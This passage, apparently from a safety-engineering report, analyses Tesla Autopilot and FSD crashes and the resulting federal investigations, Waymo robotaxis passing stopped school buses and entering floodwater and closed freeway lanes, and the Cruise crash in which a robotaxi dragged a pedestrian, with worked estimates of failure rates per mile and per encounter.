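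The third fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, happened on a freeway, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. The car steered out of its lane into the paved triangle where an exit splits off, and hit the barrier at the end. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to a driver who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the car had steered towards the same place days earlier, and that the driver had told relatives this had happened several times. Autopilot's failure rate was evidently much higher at this exit, which was on his way to work, than over all freeways.

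The NTSB can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order a carmaker to make them. It made recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars after the Williston crash. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB also asked federal agencies to verify that carmakers have built in a safeguard to prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. A warning in the owner's manual would not meet that request, because the safeguard has to be part of the system.

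The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has the power to seek a recall. In 2017, it closed its investigation of the Williston crash without identifying a defect trend. But NHTSA wrote in its report, as quoted by The Verge Today, that Tesla had considered during development that drivers might use Autopilot "outside preferred environments and conditions". Both Tesla and NHTSA therefore knew before the Delray Beach crash that drivers might use Autopilot this way.

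In 2020 the NTSB made another attempt, asking NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeability of misuse, and drivers' ability to use the system outside its ODD together posed an unreasonable risk (NHTSA, 2020).

### NHTSA's findings and the recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot crashed into stopped emergency vehicles, and expanded it in 2022. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road. In the remaining 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently by accident,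 and the car drifted off the road.

NHTSA described using Autopilot in low-traction conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations. Nearly a third of the 467 crashes therefore happened in conditions where Tesla had advised against using it, although wet roads are common. NHTSA did not publish a breakdown by type of road, so the total number of crashes outside the ODD is uncertain.

Drivers should have been able to prevent many of the frontal crashes. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard: at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and less than 2 seconds in only 8. These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention.

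One of the crashes repeated the pattern of Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, killing one person.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part. Tesla was an outlier among the makers of Level 2 systems that NHTSA compared. Tesla's Autosteer resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

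Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 for an over-the-air software update. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The update made warnings more prominent, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

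Drivers could still use Autopilot away from highways. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the only change on this point, stricter attention checks when the car approached traffic controls on other roads. This change probably would not have helped at Williston, because the crossing there was uncontrolled.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and the mix of crashes was almost the same as before.

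| Type of crash | Up to August 2023 | With the update installed |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off Autosteer unintentionally | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

Twenty crashes is a small sample, and the mix of crash types could stay the same even if the update lowered the rate of all three. To measure the rate, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the update. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent drivers from switching off only half of Autopilot was optional in the recalled cars, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving.

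By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update prevented crashes. A Digital Trends chronology from October 2026 lists no outcome for the query.

### Whether a supervising driver is enough

Tesla argues that the driver is responsible. After the Mountain View crash, it said the accident could have happened only if the driver was not watching the road. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes Tesla's response to the 2023 recall, in which the company argued that customers are safer if they can choose when to use Autopilot, and that when used properly it "provides safety benefits on all road classes".

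This is a serious argument because at Level 2 a person is driving, and an attentive person can handle a crossing lorry even if the software can't. If Autopilot helps attentive drivers on ordinary roads, blocking it there would make them less safe. The system's ODD would then describe where the software works best rather than where people may use it.

As evidence, Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one for every 1.4 million miles when drivers were not using it. But if drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, part of the difference comes from the roads. Tesla's figures also miss many crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives crash data only when a safety device such as an airbag deploys, and that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States.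 To support its claim about all road classes, Tesla would have to compare crash rates with and without Autopilot on the same kinds of road.

The two agencies do not deny that drivers are responsible. The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first among the causes in Tempe, and also named the driver's inattention at Delray Beach. But they answer Tesla that inattention is a predictable effect of automation that usually works, so a manufacturer has to design for it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 out of 100, the same number get through.

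Uber's experience supports the agencies' view. Its operator was paid to supervise the car, on a short loop and with a camera pointed at her, and she still watched television. Tesla's customers have less reason to stay alert. Both companies relied on an assumption about how people would behave, much as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

Juries can divide responsibility for a crash. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for another Autopilot crash in 2019 and liable for about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

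The two companies needed different remedies, however. Uber had allowed its cars on city streets without software that could properly predict a common event there, so it had to improve the software or keep the cars off those streets. Tesla had left crossing traffic out of Autopilot's design, a reasonable choice for a highway feature, but had not stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. It could have left the driving software unchanged and blocked Autopilot on roads like the one in Delray Beach. Narrowing the ODD would not have helped, since that road was already outside it.

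### Federal investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Level 2 system for city streets as well as highways, so intersections and traffic lights are part of its normal use. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million vehicles after more than 50 reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. NHTSA noted that this behaviour seemed most frequent at intersections.

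NHTSA is also investigating how FSD behaves when its cameras cannot see well. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and follows nine incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died. FSD is supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, much as an automated driving system has to detect that it is leaving its ODD. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, FSD failed to detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, such as sun glare and fog, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated the detection, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

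The analysis was still active in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes than Tesla reported, because limitations in Tesla's data made them hard to identify. It is separately investigating Tesla for delays in reporting crashes.

New crashes continue to raise the question of who was in control. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, describes a case that appears to support Tesla's emphasis on the driver. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. The following month, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD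 engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used federal filings to report further deaths, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

Tesla's robotaxis, unlike the cars it sells with FSD, use an automated driving system, so Tesla could not blame their speeding on a customer's failure to supervise. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reports, none of which describes a crash. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

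## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so the company can't blame an inattentive one, as Tesla has done. In 2025 and 2026, the taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, on city streets where the taxis worked every day.

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign from its left side. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median. The rules vary on wider roads.

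### NHTSA's inference from one event

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, turned left and drove away along its other side. It passed the crossing control arm, close to children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop sign. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident.

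NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. It had only one report but wrote that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high", citing its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in two million miles would happen about once a week. The failure shown on television was also unlikely to be the first. If outsiders notice 1 such event in 10, one known event suggests about ten in all.

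This reasoning assumes that the taxis were about as likely to fail during the earlier miles as on 22 September. Waymo's later explanation of the cause made that assumption doubtful, although NHTSA's conclusion turned out to be right.

### The counts from Austin and Atlanta

The best records come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. By late October 2025, the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October, the district asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. Waymo replied on 5 November that software updates were in place.

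On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote again. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD, 2025) now counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's reassurance. In one, a taxi passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. These five do not prove that the new software was faulty, because Waymo did not finish installing it across the fleet until 17 November. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief on a video from 1 December, in which a taxi passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. This violation is harder to explain by an unfinished installation, because it came after 17 November.

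Later counts differ by date and by who was counting.

| Date of the count | Counted by | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Austin school district | Illegal passes since August 2025 | 12 |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin school district | Illegal passes since August 2025 | 19 |
| December 2025 | Atlanta school district | Illegal passes since May 2025 | 6 |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled software, 25 September to 14 November | 12 |
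| Mid-January 2026 | Austin school district | Illegal passes since August 2025 | 24 |
| 29 January 2026 | Atlanta school district | Illegal passes since May 2025 | 9 |

Blad's late-January count for Austin is 23 incidents, one fewer than the district had already confirmed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, from November 2026, still gives 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, although those counts were about a year old by then.

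The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem. This would have restricted the ODD by time of day. It would have nearly eliminated the taxis' exposure to school buses without any change to the software, but Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service a day. Waymo refused, according to the police chief. In 2026 it did restrict its taxis' freeway driving after trouble in construction zones, as it told NHTSA in a later recall.

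### The software release of August 2025

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would pause the service as the district wanted, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so Waymo, which owned them, had nothing more to do.

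Waymo explained the fault in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the system not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, but a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out.

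The filing does not give the new method's predictions. A forecast that the bus was about to pull away would have had this effect, because a vehicle waiting in front of a departing bus holds it up. Two sensible instructions conflict at a stopped school bus, since the taxi should not obstruct the bus but must not pass it either. The new software stopped the first instruction from overriding the second.

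This failure didn't require a sensor or computer to break, so it is the kind that ISO 21448 covers. Engineers try to move scenarios out of the standard's hazardous areas, but this release moved a familiar scenario back in without anyone at Waymo knowing. In the formula for the overall failure rate, the exposure stayed the same and the conditional failure probability rose.

Only the miles driven after mid-September therefore provide evidence about this fault, which excludes the 100 million miles that Waymo's system had driven by July 2025. The 22 September event came about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet, so there was little time for earlier failures from the same cause. However, Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of passes, which implies that some passes had occurred before the increase. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's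 *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) also reports six incidents "since May", three months before the release. If the district's dates are correct, the August release cannot explain all of them.

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's buses, gave an account that does not quite match Waymo's. He told School Transportation News that the taxis treated a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops and then goes on, which fits the filing. But he added that some did not stop at all before reaching the bus (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, January 2026).

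### Failures per mile and per encounter

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025. That is 50 days, or about seven weeks. At two million miles a week the fleet drove about 14.3 million miles in that time:

$$\frac{12}{14.3 \text{ million miles}} \approx 0.84 \text{ per million miles}$$

Most of the miles behind Waymo's rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles had no stopped school bus in them, so the number of encounters with stopped school buses is a better denominator. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, as well as the ODD in each area and whether each incident had happened inside that ODD.

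Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote in a statement of 23 January 2026, quoted by Blad, that the taxis safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If this means between 1,000 and 5,000 a week, and was also true in the autumn, the fleet had between about 7,100 and 35,700 encounters in the seven weeks and received one citation for every 600 to 3,000 of them.

The range depends on an assumption about what "thousands" means, and the real failure rate was probably higher than either end. Peña did not say that all those buses had stopped, and if some were moving, there were fewer chances to fail. Citations also undercount failures, because the police issue one only if a camera or an officer records the pass and somebody follows it up. In its filing, Waymo mentions a pass at 5 mph on 22 September that it found through its monitoring and that led to no citation. If the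 true number of failures in the seven weeks was 25 instead of 12, the rate was one per 290 to 1,400 encounters.

The choice of period matters as much as the choice of unit. Spreading the same 12 citations over a full year, at two million miles a week, gives 0.12 per million miles, about a seventh of the rate while the faulty version was on the road. Both rates are correct, but the lower one includes miles driven by versions without the fault.

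A failure of this frequency is also easy to miss before release. If Waymo had tested the August software on 500 stopped school buses, the chance of seeing no failure would have been about 43% at a rate of 1 in 600, and about 85% at 1 in 3,000. After release, the whole fleet would probably receive its first citation within days. A company with recordings of thousands of encounters therefore has good reason to replay them against each new release, even one meant to improve something else.

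### Comparison with human drivers

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Peña defends Waymo by saying that the November updates brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", but he gives no figures specific to school buses.

Human drivers pass many stopped school buses. A national association of school transport directors estimates from its surveys that there are 42 million violations a year. In Austin, cameras record a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the school district hired its current camera company. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny part of that total, but Waymo also accounts for very little of Austin's traffic.

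A fair comparison also needs the number of encounters for human drivers, which nobody seems to have counted. If each of the 519 buses makes 20 stops a day on 180 school days, and five drivers meet the bus at each stop, there are 9.3 million encounters, and drivers pass illegally in about one in 1,300. The rate would be about one in 530 with two drivers at each stop, and about one in 4,000 with fifteen. These guesses cover the whole range calculated for the faulty Waymo software. Based on the public numbers, the taxis could have been several times better or worse than human drivers in the autumn of 2025.

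Waymo has stronger evidence about crashes in general. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the vehicles are safer. However, these figures cover all driving, and stopped school buses are a small part of that.

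None of the passes led to a collision. Waymo told NHTSA that the taxis' pedestrian sensors worked normally while they drove past the buses, so a taxi would presumably have braked for a child it could see. This is a good reason to think each pass was much less dangerous than the same manoeuvre by a driver looking at a phone. The absence of collisions is weak evidence on its own, because Austin and Atlanta had counted only 33 passes by the end of January 2026. By the rule of three, that many passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 9% per pass.

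### The remote assistant's answer

The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a pass with a different immediate cause.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two lanes in each direction and no median. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

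The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A car behind the taxi did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

This event gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, since four of them had passed the bus while the taxi stood still. But it does not show that having a person in the loop makes the system reliable, because the taxi and the agent together failed at a task that the taxi had begun correctly, whoever made the mistake.

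Even occasional errors by agents could matter. Suppose a taxi asks for help at 1 in 100 stopped school buses and agents give the wrong answer 1 time in 20. Remote assistance would then cause one illegal pass in 2,000 encounters, which is within the range estimated for the software fault. Waymo could train its agents better or show them clearer video. It could also have the taxi wait whenever its sensors detect a possible stopped school bus, whatever the agent replies, because an unnecessary wait lasts only a minute or so and passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk.

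The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Violations after the fix

In early December 2025, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of the Austin district's buses and a parking lot, according to School Transportation News. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's staff asked. Hafezizadeh said Waymo had another two or three violations after that.

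On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number" of reported passes during its first investigation, and that most of them happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. A recall query is an inquiry rather than a finding, but it can lead to another recall.

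NHTSA did not publish the total. According to Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the opening document marks the total as confidential and lists eight citations from Austin separately.

A majority after the fix shows that violations continued, but not that the fix made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it. The query opened about 50 weeks later, and school was in session for roughly 35 of those weeks. If NHTSA's reports included 20 passes from the nine weeks and 28 from the 35, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by nearly two-thirds. But if all 28 had happened by January, the rate would have gone up. NHTSA has not given the dates needed to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

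The Austin district's count of new violations fell from seven in the three weeks before 20 November to five in the eight weeks after it, though those eight weeks included the Christmas holidays. At most about a third of its 24 violations by mid-January happened after the remedy date. NHTSA's post-remedy majority must therefore include later events, or events from other cities or Waymo's own records. NHTSA's demand for every incident Waymo knew about may also have revealed passes that no school district had recorded.

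Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If that account is complete, it is considerable evidence of progress. At the autumn 2025 rate of about 1.7 citations a week, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, receiving none means that the citation rate had very probably fallen to less than a tenth of what it was.

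Changes other than better software could have contributed, such as fewer trips near schools or less enforcement. The claim also comes from Waymo alone, and it concerns citations, while NHTSA counts reported passes. Both statements could be true if most of the passes after the remedy happened between November and March. In that case, the November remedy was inadequate, and a later change to the software or service did more to solve the problem.

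### Whether the training data were to blame

Waymo's stated cause does not fit well with Koopman's claim that every mistake without an equipment defect reflects a gap in the training data. The taxis had stopped or were stopping for the buses, so the system had recognised that it should yield. Earlier versions had the same feature for priority vehicles and did not show this behaviour, and Waymo probably did not have more examples of school buses then than in August 2025. The described remedy changed which instruction takes precedence. Nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests a shortage of examples, which would be surprising in a fleet with thousands of encounters a week.

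A defender of Koopman's view could reply that the new prediction method was a learned model, and that it might have had too few examples of buses that stand still for a long time before moving. This is possible, since the filing does not describe how Waymo trained the method. But it would have to be supported by evidence, such as a test in which adding examples of long stops fixed the fault while the order of precedence stayed the same.

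The older definition by Kane, Black and Koopman fits the case better because it includes any situation that unexpectedly activates a defect in the requirements or the design. By that definition, the stopped school bus became an edge case only in September 2025, although the buses, streets and children were the same as in July.

The passes after the remedy may have other causes. On 12 January the taxi sent a query about whether the vehicle in view was a school bus with active signals, although the light was good and the bus had two stop arms out. Its software may have recognised this bus less confidently than others, possibly because of poor coverage in the training data, or it may have been designed to send such queries as a precaution. The December parking-lot session does not help decide between these explanations, because four hours with seven buses would have added very little to the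 encounters the fleet records in an ordinary week.

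## Cruise's dragged pedestrian and Waymo's flooded roads

Robotaxis encounter stopped school buses every school day, but they seldom encounter a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into their lane, or a deeply flooded road. A company has better reason to call a failure in one of these situations rare than to call a school bus failure rare. But an unusual situation can still reveal a serious weakness, and many vehicles may encounter it on the same day.

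### The Cruise crash step by step

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was accelerating away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

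Two outside firms examined the crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for technical causes, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined their findings into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Times below are in seconds after the robotaxi first touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at 5.5 mph |
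| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's; the robotaxi has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer sends commands to steer and brake |
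| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop, after running over her |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi sped up while the woman was in its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She had left the lane by then, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. The robotaxi eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle. According to Exponent, it would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

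The dragging resulted from a separate decision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose how to respond to a collision based on features such as the point of impact and the other people or vehicles involved. In many cases the robotaxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found two other errors behind the decision: the software failed to locate the woman, and it got the robotaxi's own position wrong.

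The robotaxi had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer, but it moved again to reach a minimal risk condition. It waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, so the remote assistants could not intervene. It stopped again because its wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which the software registered as a loss of control. Had it not stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design them to move so quickly. He argues that a brief wait for a remote assistant would have been worth the obstruction.

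### An event every 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise did not immediately take its other robotaxis off the road. According to Koopman, its chief executive defended this decision by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". The full sequence is surely rare, since another driver had to hit a pedestrian and throw her into the robotaxi's lane. But Koopman argues that collisions caused by other people are to be expected, and that robotaxis should respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

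In its recall report, Cruise described the defect more broadly, saying the robotaxi might wrongly pull over after hitting any pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. That would include someone who had tripped in the road. The Nissan helps explain how the woman came to be there, but the dragging depended on how the software interpreted the impact.

Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" in the same report, but also estimated how often something like it could happen again. After about three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. It did not publish the calculation. For a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, the interval would be

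$$\frac{10 \text{ million}}{2 \text{ million}} = 5 \text{ weeks} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{100 \text{ million}}{2 \text{ million}} = 50 \text{ weeks}$$

or between about one and ten such collisions a year. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles from all causes together, so a single software fault that threatens serious injury this often is hard to dismiss.

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% if they happen once in 10 million miles, and about 5% if they happen once in 100 million. One crash is too little evidence to establish the rate, but it is more consistent with the pessimistic end of Cruise's range.

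The estimate also combines how often the situation arises with how likely the system is to fail when it does. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian on the ground once in 10 million miles and always drags them would have the same overall failure rate as one that has such a collision once in a million miles and drags the person 1 time in 10. Cruise's engineers would need to know which of the two their cars more closely resembled, because the second hits ten times as many people over the same distance.

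In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the new version would have kept the robotaxi stationary after its first stop on 2 October. The recall did not address the missed chances to avoid hitting the woman. Cruise's stated aim was "to make these events even rarer" (Fortune, 2023). The update could do this only by lowering the conditional failure probability, the chance that a robotaxi fails once a pedestrian is on the ground in front of it, because it would not change how often pedestrians end up there.

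By then Cruise had no driverless cars on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise had paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

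### Flooded roads in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WDBO. Another empty Waymo robotaxi had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

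The sensors worked correctly on 20 April, but the response was wrong. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo had overcorrected an earlier fault, in which some of its vehicles stopped in traffic for small puddles. Waymo's report does not give a cause. If SFist is right, Waymo's attempt to reduce a frequent nuisance caused a rarer and more dangerous failure.

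Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on 24 April to issue a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", in effect narrowing the ODD. It used weather controls and new maps to keep its taxis away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

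The interim remedy failed to keep the taxis out of floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Such alerts were only one input to Waymo's weather monitoring, but the others evidently did not keep its taxis off the flooded streets in time.

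Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the taxis. Her usual 20-minute journey took two and a half hours, and the taxi got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church parking lot, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It stood there for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself.
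- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily. An agent had to reverse it out again.

The first stop shows that a fallback can fail for the same reason as ordinary driving, because the taxi has to recognise that a parking lot is flooded to avoid stopping there. The second stop also differs from the recalled fault, in which a taxi noticed the water and slowed down. Waymo had defined the defect as a problem on higher-speed roads, which excluded the parking lot.

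The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* concludes that Waymo's "software patch" did not work. This is a little misleading, since the interim remedy limited where and when the taxis drove and was not meant to teach them to handle deep water. The article's claim that "floods are not edge cases" is better supported, because heavy rain is routine in Atlanta and San Antonio, though most heavy rain does not make a road impassable. Waymo has not published how often its taxis meet impassable water or how often they turn back, so outsiders cannot calculate the probability that a taxi fails when it meets such water.

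The Atlanta storm delayed "a handful" of Waymo's taxis, and one other taxi there needed recovery. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio remained closed. Waymo later resumed service. It did not answer the newspaper's question about what a taxi would do if the road flooded because of a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

### Closed freeway lanes

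Waymo also limited its taxis' freeway driving after they entered closed sections of freeway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. The taxis had driven past closure signs at the entrance ramps and into construction zones planned by the road authorities. The limit remained until Waymo had put in place measures to improve how the taxis detected and responded to closures.

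Despite these measures, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

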